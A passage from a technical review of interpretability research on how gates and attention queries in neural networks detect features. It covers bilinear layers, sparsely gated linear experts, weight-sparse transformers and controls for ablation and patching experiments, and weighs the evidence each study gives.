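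Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In the heads that carry "Sally" forward, the largest terms came from two kinds of match, one with names in general and one with names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical aunt names.

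With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, they found two matches between query and key features that work independently. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query and key matched each other. The constant part of the query also matched names, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

The clearest evidence about queries comes from a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). The relevant heads had "opposite" features on the query side. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began producing synonyms of "petit" instead. Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) splits scores similarly on another opposites task.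 It labels the features that most activate one layer-8 query as expressions of large quantity.

Each of these explanations covers a single prompt. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play the same role in all text, so the examples are weak evidence of selectivity. They also had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to get the effect in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

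The method also explains scores rather than attention weights, which depend on the scores at other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for those positions, but they still have to find the important positions by hand. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the same limitation for scores calculated from dictionary features, which can't show which key gets the most attention for a given query.

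A match may also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared sparse models of attention that let each feature use any combination of heads with models that limited each feature to one head. The restricted models usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and their features seemed harder to interpret. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. If the results are confirmed, one head's query will often be only part of a detector.

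### Rules for first-layer attention

Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, and found that the features don't explain why the attention went where it did. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* is an attempt to explain this with rules about pairs of query and key features. Its experiments used GPT-2 small, and many of its examples come from the first layer, where input features correspond closely to tokens.

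The basic form is the skip-gram rule, such as "If … then". It predicts that an output feature will be active when the current token is "then" and "If" occurred anywhere earlier. Both the rule's attention score and its value score must be positive. The attention score measures how well the query feature matches the key feature, and the value score measures how much the key feature raises the output feature once it receives attention.

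For the "If … then" feature, "If" has a value score of 0.139. Its attention score is 0.132 with "then", 0.089 with "Then" and 0.088 with "you". The scores suggest that the query side responds to more than "then", since "you" scores two thirds as high. Someone who read only the strongest recorded examples would call the query side a detector of "then", because those examples all fit "If … then". Another first-layer feature has "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" on the key side and words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat" on the query side, so describing it takes a longer list of rules.

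To test the rules, the researchers took 100 output features from each head. For each feature, they chose up to 10,000 candidate pairs from the weights, ranked them, and predicted a response wherever any selected rule applied. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, and predictions were better in early layers than in late ones. Ranking pairs by their measured effect on the output found more of the responses with fewer rules than ranking by weights alone, but it produced more false predictions.

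This evaluation favours recall over precision. Long lists of rules benefit most, because each extra rule can catch another true response, and the random examples contain few near misses for it to match wrongly. The good results are therefore better evidence that the rules cover a feature's strong responses than that the feature is selective.

Some features also depend on what is absent from the text. One first-layer feature responds at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not when "twitter" comes between them. When "com" is the current token, the attention score is 0.079 for "://" and 0.097 for "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is close to zero (−0.007), so "twitter" seems to suppress the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://". The paper calls such a token a distractor and the rule that describes this pattern an absence rule.

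A label based on top examples would miss distractors, because the feature responds weakly to texts that contain them and those texts never reach the top of the list. Distractors seem to be common. The paper found one for most features overall, and for more than a quarter even in the first layer. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and responses to those texts were lower on average.

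The count may include many distractors that hardly matter. An input feature counts as a distractor if its attention score is higher than the original key's and its value score is negative, even slightly. Of the 24,576 input features, some will meet both conditions by chance. A comparison with randomly chosen query-key pairs would show how many to expect.

The researchers also tested distractors directly in the first layer by adding one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of texts that matched a rule. The more copies they added, the lower the output feature's average response. Any extra word would cause part of this drop by taking some of the attention and shifting the later tokens, but the published test didn't compare the distractor with neutral words. If the distractor lowered the response much more than a neutral word did, that would be good evidence that the current token's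 query gives the distractor a high score.

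## Training models whose gates are easier to read

The methods so far take a trained model as it is. Researchers can also change the architecture or the training to make the gates easier to read, as in the Temporal Fusion Transformer for forecasting. To show that such a change works, they need to compare the new model with an ordinary one on accuracy and on the same test of readability. Most of the studies below compare accuracy, but only the work on models with few connections also tests the readability of ordinary models.

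### Bilinear layers

Shazeer tested only the accuracy of the bilinear layer, which is SwiGLU without the SiLU function. Sharkey (2023) argued in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that this layer is much easier to analyse.

His argument starts from an ordinary ReLU neuron, which in effect multiplies its pre-activation by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. Suppose the feature "speech verb" adds 2 to the pre-activation and "past tense" subtracts 3. The multiplier is 1 when only "speech verb" is present and 0 when both features are. The effect of one feature therefore depends on all the others, and the only way to find the multiplier is to run the calculation. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is the dot product $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ itself, so "speech verb" always adds 2 to it.

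The drawback is that a bilinear gate almost never closes. A gate value of −3 passes as much of the signal as a value of 3, but with the opposite sign.

Because the layer has no curve, an analyst can summarise everything it does to one output direction in a single matrix. Let neuron $a$ have gate weights $w_a$, up weights $v_a$ and output weights $o_a$. The layer's output along a direction $u$, such as the direction that makes the word "good" more likely, is

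$$\sum_a (u\cdot o_a)(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)\;=\;x^\top M x,\qquad M=\sum_a (u\cdot o_a)\,w_av_a^\top$$

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $B=(M+M^\top)/2$ and an antisymmetric part $A=(M-M^\top)/2$. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing, because $x^\top Ax$ is a single number and therefore equals its own transpose, $x^\top A^\top x=-x^\top Ax$. Only zero equals its own negative. The output is therefore $x^\top Bx$, and a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to each other, which gives

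$$x^\top Bx=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is an input pattern. Patterns with positive eigenvalues raise the output along $u$, and patterns with negative eigenvalues lower it.

Take one neuron with gate weights $(1,0)$, up weights $(0,1)$ and $u\cdot o=1$. Its output is $x_1x_2$, and

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and −½, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. For the input $(2,1)$, the two eigenvectors contribute 2.25 and −0.25, which add up to 2. For $(2,0)$, they contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. The neuron responds only when both inputs are present, because the first eigenvector's contribution raises the output and the second's cancels it when only one input is present.

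Neither eigenvector is the gate vector or the up vector. A layer with two neurons that compute $(x_1+x_2)^2/4$ and $-(x_1-x_2)^2/4$ would also produce $x_1x_2$ when their outputs are added. The two layers have the same $B$, but their gate weights would suggest different detectors. The method therefore finds patterns that the whole layer detects for a chosen output, and doesn't interpret individual gates.

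Squaring also removes the sign. The inputs $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ both give 2, so in a forecasting model an eigenvector shaped like the step filter would respond equally to a step up and a step down. Constants in the layer can break this symmetry, because $(w\cdot x+b)(v\cdot x+c)$ contains terms linear in $x$.

The algebra is especially convenient in the first layer. Leaving normalisation aside, the input is $x=e+c$, where $e$ is the current token's embedding and $c$ is what attention has added. The output splits exactly into three parts:

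$$x^\top Bx=e^\top Be+2\,e^\top Bc+c^\top Bc$$

An analyst can list the first part for the whole vocabulary. The middle part gives the effect of the context on the current token's contribution. If $e=(2,0)$ and $c=(0,1)$ in the example above, the first and last parts are 0 and the middle part is 2, so a list by token alone would show no response. Sharkey derives this kind of expansion for a one-layer transformer, in which the attention weights still depend on the text.

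### Digits and the word "not"

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on small image classifiers with an embedding, one bilinear layer and an output layer. They used the output direction for each class as $u$ and multiplied the eigenvectors by the embedding weights to turn them into pictures, just as a composite filter turns gate weights into a piece of a time series.

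For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. On pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The top eigenvectors of models trained from different random starts had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they depend much less on the training run than single neurons in GPT-2 do.

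The eigenvectors formed clear pictures only when random noise was added to the training images. Without the noise, they concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, which exposed overfitting that the accuracy figures did not show.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a classifier on a task with a known answer: output "true" if an image resembles one particular "1" or its photographic negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the hidden target. This is an easy case because $\lambda(e\cdot x)^2$ is large for both a pattern and its opposite, which is almost exactly the rule the model had to learn.

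For language, they trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The inner layers of a language model have no classes to serve as $u$, so they took output directions from a sparse autoencoder. One of the autoencoder's features responds at words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "nice" more likely. In a text like "The wolf was mean. He was not", the context favors a negative word, and this feature shifts the prediction towards a positive one.

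Its matrix works like the 2×2 example. Features for negation and features that favour negative words have a strong positive interaction, but either kind alone has almost no effect. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel out, but adding "not" strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

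Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation using only these two eigenvectors, with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Even the higher figure leaves about 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, and they didn't remove the eigenvectors to check whether the model's next word changed.

In a broader test of many features in three bilinear language models, a single eigenvector predicted the strength of active features with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the layer's weights were the same and the autoencoder's reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. So in deeper layers, the method still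 relies on recorded activations, because they determine the output directions.

The bilinear model performed slightly worse than the SwiGLU model. After the same number of passes through TinyStories, their losses were 1.337 and 1.321, and after the same training time, they were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues didn't make a similar comparison for readability. They expect a similar circuit to be harder to find in a conventional layer, which is plausible, but they didn't look for one there.

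### A gentler curve

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to keep the readable eigenvectors without the loss in performance. They put a curve back into the gate, but one that stays closer to a straight line for negative inputs:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{z-c\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)}{1+\lambda|z|},\qquad c=0.01,\quad \lambda=0.5$$

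A pre-activation of 2 gives a gate value of 0.995, −2 gives −0.995, and 10 gives only 1.67. When the gate and up branches are equal, the product behaves like a square that shrinks for large inputs, which gives the function its name. SiLU nearly closes the gate for very negative inputs, whereas this function gives the same magnitude as for the corresponding positive input, with the opposite sign. The sign of the gate weights is therefore arbitrary, like that of the up weights, which removes one reason for reading the gate branch rather than the up branch.

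They compared the curve with other gates on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and TinyStories. The table gives the final losses, where lower is better.

| Curve in the gate | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (bilinear) | 0.1431 | 0.5672 | 1.9065 |
| signed and shrunk quadratic | 0.0834 | 0.3890 | 1.9020 |
| SiLU (SwiGLU) | 0.0728 | 0.3605 | 1.9042 |
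| GELU | 0.0680 | 0.3599 | 1.9061 |

The new curve clearly beats the bilinear layer on images. Abohwo and Mosen write that it also reaches a lower final loss there than every other option, but in their results it ranks behind SwiGLU and GELU. On TinyStories it comes first, but the results in the table differ by less than 0.005, and they averaged over five runs only for the image data. The language model was also tiny, with four layers and 128-number vectors, and its sample stories are barely coherent.

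To measure readability, the researchers compared the new layer's eigenvectors with those of a bilinear layer trained on the same images. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and none fell below 0.5.

This evidence is limited because the eigenvectors describe the layer exactly only if the gate has no curve. A gate pre-activation of 10 counts as 10 in the matrix $B$ but as 1.67 in the real layer. Abohwo and Mosen show examples of classifications that the eigenvectors seem to explain, but they don't report how much of the layer's output the eigenvectors predict. They also didn't calculate eigenvectors for the SwiGLU and GELU layers in the same way. If those eigenvectors looked just as much like digits, the new curve wouldn't make the layer any easier to read.

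### Choosing a few neurons out of thousands

In SwiGLU, even a nearly closed gate lets a little through. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces the whole feed-forward layer with a large pool of neurons from which a separate gating network chooses a few. The output is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x)\,w^{\text{out}}_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gate value of neuron $i$. All other gates are exactly 0, so there is no doubt about which neurons contributed.

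Scoring thousands of neurons one by one would be slow, so the gating network uses product keys. It arranges the neurons in a square grid and scores only the rows and columns. A neuron's score is the sum of its row score and its column score. Suppose nine neurons form a 3×3 grid, the row scores are 5, 1 and 0, and the column scores are 4, 2 and −1. If the layer keeps two neurons, it keeps those at row 1, column 1 (score 9) and row 1, column 2 (score 7). In Schug's largest models the grid is 112 by 112, so 224 row and column scores are enough to score 12,544 neurons, and the layer keeps eight of them. Sixteen of these grids work in parallel, each with its own neurons.

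The row and column scores are plain dot products, with no nonlinearity applied to them. An analyst can therefore add a row's weight vector to a column's to get one gate vector per neuron, then compare that vector with the vocabulary as in SwiGLU. As long as the layer chooses the same neurons, each chosen neuron multiplies two dot products, so it behaves exactly like a bilinear neuron.

But a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron is chosen. If the second row's score in the example rises from 1 to 6, the two best neurons are in rows 1 and 2, with scores of 9 and 10, and the neuron that scored 7 is no longer chosen, although its score hasn't changed. Whether a gate is open depends on every row and column score, just as an attention weight depends on all the available keys, so the analyst has to calculate all of these scores to know which gates are open.

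The grid also limits what a single gate can detect. Each of the 12,544 gate vectors is the sum of one row vector and one column vector, drawn from a set of 224, so a neuron can be chosen largely because its row vector matches the token. Schug found that neurons in the same row or column tend to be active together. A feature may therefore belong to a row, a column or a group of neurons rather than to one gate.

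Schug compared the layer with an ordinary GELU layer, SwiGLU and two kinds of mixture of experts at four matched compute budgets, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. The new layer improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, while using many more parameters for the same compute. Schug cautions that equal compute doesn't mean equal training time on current hardware.

Adding an activation function to the neurons made the models less accurate. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity (lower is better) was 18.2 without one and between 20.6 and 21.1 with ReLU, GELU or Swish. The version without an activation function is therefore both easier to analyse and more accurate, apparently because choosing the neurons is enough to make the layer nonlinear.

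Schug tested readability on a much smaller model with four layers, trained on TinyStories. He used the gate values at each token to identify the computation there and searched other stories for tokens with the most similar values. For "dog" in the third layer, the ten closest matches were other uses of "dog" and words such as "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". For the name "Max", the matches were other names. For "wore", they had no apparent connection.

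These fingerprints probably group similar words, but ordinary activations might too. "Dog" and "kitten" are used in similar ways, so they are likely to have similar embeddings, and any smooth function of those embeddings would place them close together. Schug didn't run the same search on SwiGLU activations, which would have shown how much the new layer adds.

An intervention gives better evidence that the gates matter. Schug took prompts such as "The turtle was", which the training stories often continue with "slow", and replaced the gate values with those from a prompt about a different noun. The incoming vector stayed the same, so the swap changed only which neurons were used and how strongly. The prediction moved moderately towards the other noun's adjective, most strongly when he replaced the gates at the noun itself. Replacing the gates in all layers together worked much better than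 replacing them in any one layer. The gates as a group therefore carry some of the information linking a noun to its adjective, but the experiment doesn't identify what any single gate detects.

### Models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training rather than the layer by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the model to find the parts needed for simple hand-made tasks. The remaining neurons and residual-stream entries often matched recognisable concepts. Pruning ordinary models for the same tasks left much larger circuits. A small circuit is easier to follow, but its size doesn't show whether any one unit in it detects a feature.

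Zeros help partly because they give individual weights a fixed meaning. In an ordinary transformer with RMSNorm, one can fold the learned scales into the weight matrices and then rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the output. The gate vector still detects the same thing, but all of its entries change. In a sparse model, a rotation would fill in the zeros, so training settles on one particular set of coordinates.

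Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights make a model less capable. In a post, the OpenAI team wrote that these sparse models are extremely expensive to train and deploy. The team considers it unlikely that anyone will use the method directly to train frontier models.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in these models have a describable function across all text, not just in one task. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs that each test for a property such as "this token is a digit". The researchers then gave each program a recovery score, the share of the damage from zeroing the weight that disappears when they restore it only where the property holds,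 and an inverse score, the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else.

A weight passes for a property if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the property holds at no more than half of all positions. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss is still 0.0001 higher after restoring the weight only at digits, recovery is 0.9. If it is still 0.0008 higher after restoring the weight everywhere except at digits, inverse is 0.2, and the weight passes for "digit". A property that held at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5 on both measures and fail.

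With 100 attempts per weight, some programs will fit the text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore cut their text into 12 slices, chose the best program on one slice and tested it on another. The strictest test used the other ten slices and required the average score to pass reliably. They studied two sparse models, one by Gao and colleagues trained on Python code and a smaller one trained on simple stories. As controls, they used two ordinary "dense" models, one with the same architecture and training text as the story model, and Pythia-70m, which was trained on general text.

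| Share of nonzero weights that passed | Same slice | One new slice | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the abstract, 12 to 31 per cent of the sparse models' weights have one working description, but that range doesn't match any column of these results. The strictest test supports 10 to 15 per cent. The share also varies by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the programs, but the sparse models did better with all four that the researchers tried.

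Comparing models with the same architecture makes this a stronger test of readability than the studies of bilinear and sparsely gated layers. It still favours sparse models in one respect, because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights. Removing one has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. A dense gate could detect speech verbs perfectly through the combined effect of thousands of weights, none of which would pass the test alone. The dense models' low scores therefore show that their individual weights are hard to describe, but not that their gates are.

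Most of the successful programs simply checked one token, and few looked beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. This is partly a limit of the test, since a short program can't easily express "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the code model helps prevent a string from closing too early. The best program for this weight scored −0.98 when programs could check only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also look back up to eight tokens.

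### The speech-verb neuron

Single weights can add information to a label for a whole neuron, as neuron 2461 in the sparse story model shows. It is an ungated GELU neuron in layer 1, which is probably the second layer because the paper's weight names count from 0. Its pre-activation averages −2.0, rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 on words such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and falls to around −7 on "is" and "are". From these recordings alone, one would call it a speech-verb detector.

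It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects and sorted them by their descriptions:

| Group | Weights | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| raise the response to speech verbs | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered" |
| lower the response to verbs of thinking | 3 | "thought", "believed" |
| lowers the response to modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| respond to punctuation | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
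| respond to narrower cases | 3 | "as", "called out" |

The weights for "thought" and "believed" are the most informative. These words appear in much the same places as "said", so a detector of speech verbs has to exclude them, and this neuron's weights do. A list of top activations would never show these weights, because they keep words off that list.

The strong negative responses matter less than their size suggests. GELU turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into almost exactly 0, so lowering the response to "is" to −7 hardly changes the neuron's output. A negative weight makes much difference only at words that would otherwise activate the neuron.

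Some of the labels are uncertain. The weight for modal verbs had a recovery of only 0.27, far below the threshold, but the researchers still grouped it by its description. Each weight also multiplies one entry of the residual stream, and that entry already contains what earlier layers wrote to it. A label such as "commas between clauses" may therefore describe the entry as much as the weight. Comparing it with the labels of other weights that multiply the same entry would help separate the two.

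### Do the findings apply to ordinary models?

What we learn from reading a bilinear or sparse model may not apply to an ordinary model trained on the same text, which may solve the problem differently. One way to connect the two is to convert an ordinary model into a bilinear one. SwiGLU's curve is $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$ with $\beta=1$, and at $\beta=0$ it becomes the straight line $z/2$, which makes the gate bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to 0 in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of training, then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with $\beta$ kept at 1.

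The small increase suggests that the curve isn't essential to most of what the model has learned. It doesn't show that the gates kept their features, because the weights may have changed over the 400 million tokens. Comparing each gate vector before and after the conversion would be a simple first check.

An analyst can also approximate a model without changing it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* derives the best quadratic approximation to an ordinary feed-forward layer, with or without gates, and applies the same eigenvector method to the result. The approximation's $R^2$ measures how much of the real layer the eigenvectors describe. This would provide a check missing from Abohwo and Mosen's study, which assumes that the eigenvectors remain accurate when the gate is nonlinear.

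Single weights are the least likely to carry over to dense models, given how few passed in the dense controls. Whole neurons are more promising than single weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe the computation in ordinary language models as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which suggests that some of the simplicity exists without special training.

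In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues but presented evidence that the readable circuits pruned from sparse models don't reflect how the full model computes its answers. This objection applies less to the single-weight tests, which remove one weight and leave the rest of the model running.

Little of this work applies to attention queries. Pearce et al. and Schug changed only the feed-forward layers, and Schug says attention still needs the same treatment. The sparse models also have sparse attention weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show one such weight with a clear description. But they sampled only feed-forward weights for their pass rates, so it is unknown how many query weights would pass, even in models built to be readable.

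## What happens when detectors are removed or altered

Researchers can test whether a model uses a gate or query by ablating it or by patching it. Patching replaces its value with the value it takes on another input. To patch a query, for example, they run a language model on "Mary said" and on "Mary slept", then replace the query at "said" with the one from "slept". If the prediction moves towards the one for "Mary slept", the query carries some of the difference between the two verbs. They can also copy a value from an input the model handles correctly into one it gets wrong, to see which component restores the right answer.

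*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that affect an ablation's result but that researchers often leave implicit: the replacement value, the measure of the output, and the inputs that supply the reference values.

### How an intervention can mislead

Patching, like zeroing, can push a network into states that never occur on real data. Suppose a neuron's gate opens only when its up value is positive, so its activation never falls far below 0. Patching in a gate value of 2 on an input where the up value is −3 gives an activation of −6. The prediction may change a lot, but that change shows little about what the neuron does on ordinary text.

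*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This can switch on dormant circuits, and the result can seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a dispute about how often patches work through such circuits in practice. A basic control is to compare the altered activations with recorded ones and repeat the experiment with values from other real inputs. For a gated neuron, one can also patch the gate and up values together from the same input, which guarantees an activation that really occurs.

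A small effect can also mislead, because another component may do the same job. If two gates detect jumps and the forecast changes when either one opens, removing one gate has no effect, but removing both does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a small transformer that recognises nine speakers from their vowels. On one recording, the model gave the correct speaker a probability of only 0.11. Copying in the output of any one of five first-layer attention heads from a correctly classified recording of the same speaker raised the probability above 0.78.

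Any one of those five heads was enough, so removing just one from a successful run might have had no visible effect. Removing the suspected substitutes together would reveal this redundancy. Another control is to hold later components at their original values so that they can't compensate, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention heads.

Removing a detector can also cause large damage that isn't specific to the ability being studied. Removing a gate that seems to detect speech verbs might make the model worse at predicting the names that follow them, but it might make every other prediction worse too. Removing the same number of random units is a weak control, because most units have little effect on their own. A stronger control is to remove other units until the overall damage is equal, then compare the two damaged models on the ability in question and on unrelated abilities.

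### Closing gates that are slightly negative

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, used this stronger control on the gates of large language models. Their intervention is unusually narrow. For each selected neuron, they replaced the gate's pre-activation $a$ with

$$a'=\max(a,0)$$

and left the rest of the model alone. Positive pre-activations stay the same, and negative ones become 0, where SiLU is exactly 0. The ablation therefore removes the two sign combinations in which the gate is negative.

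Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base all have gated MLPs, and the intervention acts on their gate branch. The Pythia models, which Kong and colleagues used to study training, have ordinary GELU neurons, so their training results aren't about gates.

The researchers selected neurons by the distribution of their pre-activations, not by what they seemed to detect. They recorded every neuron's pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and measured the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and a bell curve. This distance is roughly how far one has to move the values, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They then took the 1 per cent of neurons with the largest distances in each layer, or about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer. Neurons with a large distance tend to respond very differently to similar inputs,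 and selecting neurons directly by that property gave much the same results.

For the main control, they made the same change to the neurons with the smallest distances, changing more of them until the model's perplexity had risen by the same amount. This took 40 per cent of the neurons in Llama, 50 per cent in Mistral and 20 per cent in Qwen. They also tried changing a random 1 per cent of neurons.

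Both grammar tests use pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering a wide range of constructions. TSE has about 350,000 pairs on subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. The last column of the table gives the average score on eight other tests, which cover science questions, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

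| Model | Neurons changed | BLiMP | TSE | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama | selected 1% | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama | matched control | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | none | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| Mistral | selected 1% | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| Mistral | matched control | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | none | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen | selected 1% | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
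| Qwen | matched control | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, changing the selected neurons lowers TSE scores almost to the level of guessing but has a fairly small effect on the other tests. The matched control does the reverse. This double dissociation rules out the explanation that the selected neurons are just more important in general, because the control has the same effect on perplexity. It also rules out the explanation that grammar is just easier to damage, because the control leaves it almost intact. Changing the random 1 per cent of neurons lowers the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points.

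Qwen doesn't show a double dissociation on these averages. Changing its selected neurons gives slightly worse results than the control on both grammar and the other tests. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary by model, but their summary is stronger than the Qwen figures support.

The damage from the ablation is also narrower than the word "syntax" suggests. BLiMP covers far more constructions than TSE, and scores on it fell by only 2 to 5 points. Llama's BLiMP scores fell most on subject-verb agreement and on sentences that leave out a repeated word. Compared with the matched control, the ablation made determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation much harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs or adjectives.

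The researchers also reversed the sign of the selected neurons' negative gate values instead of setting them to 0. Doing this to 2 per cent of Llama's neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, and they conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. But changing −0.28 to 0.28 moves a gate twice as far as changing it to 0 and produces gate values that never occur at those pre-activations, so some of the damage may come from unnatural inputs to later layers. The ordinary ablation is better evidence because it makes a smaller change and has a matched control.

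When Kong and colleagues changed Llama four layers at a time, the four layers nearest the input had the largest effect. Changing only those raised the error on words like "ever" by 20 per cent. The effect also peaked in the earliest layers when they changed one layer at a time. These results are the most direct evidence that a language model relies on its early gates.

The ablations removed groups of gates, so they don't show what any single gate detects. To study an individual unit, the researchers examined neuron 5176 in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, an ungated model. The neuron responds very differently to words such as "for" and "the", even when their input vectors are similar. In eight of the ten most widely separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. GELU turns −0.75 into about −0.17 and −3 into almost 0, so later layers can still distinguish two tokens with these values.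 Setting both pre-activations to 0 removes the difference. An analyst who looked only at positive responses would miss these distinctions.

### Patching queries and keys separately

An ablation can show that a model depends on a query, but patching can also show which feature the query carries. Lee and colleagues patched only keys, so their experiments did not test the queries. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) patched keys and queries separately in a small transformer trained on a memory task.

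The task has two registers, each holding one symbol. At every step, the model receives an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), a register and a symbol, and must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. Suppose register 1 holds symbol 3 and the next step is "ignore, register 1, symbol 4". The correct answer is "different", and register 1 still holds symbol 3.

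The transformer has two layers with two heads each, and no MLPs or normalisation. The model the researchers analysed in detail answered every test question correctly. Its first layer gathers the instruction, register and symbol of each step into one position. Its second layer then attends mostly to the step that last stored a symbol in the current register.

To find out how the second layer selects that step, Traylor and colleagues changed one token in the input, ran the model again, and copied only the resulting second-layer keys or queries into the original run.

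| Changed token | Patched part | What happens to attention |
|---|---|---|
| "store" becomes "ignore" at the stored step | key | it leaves that step |
| the other register at the stored step | key | it moves to an earlier step with the right register |
| the other register at the current step | query | it moves to the step that last stored a symbol in the other register |
| the instruction or symbol at the current step | query | it hardly changes |

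The first three patches moved attention as expected in every test example, and the model's answer changed accordingly. The query therefore encodes which register to look up, and the key encodes which register a symbol was stored in and whether the instruction was to store it.

The last row of the table is the control for specificity. A query that responded to any change would also have moved attention when the symbol or instruction changed. This query does very well on the three requirements for a detector because it responds to the register, ignores the other two inputs, and determines the answer.

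But it is a second-layer query. When the model has to answer, the current token is the symbol, and the register is the token before it. A first-layer query at that position can't contain the register, so the first layer's attention has to bring it in.

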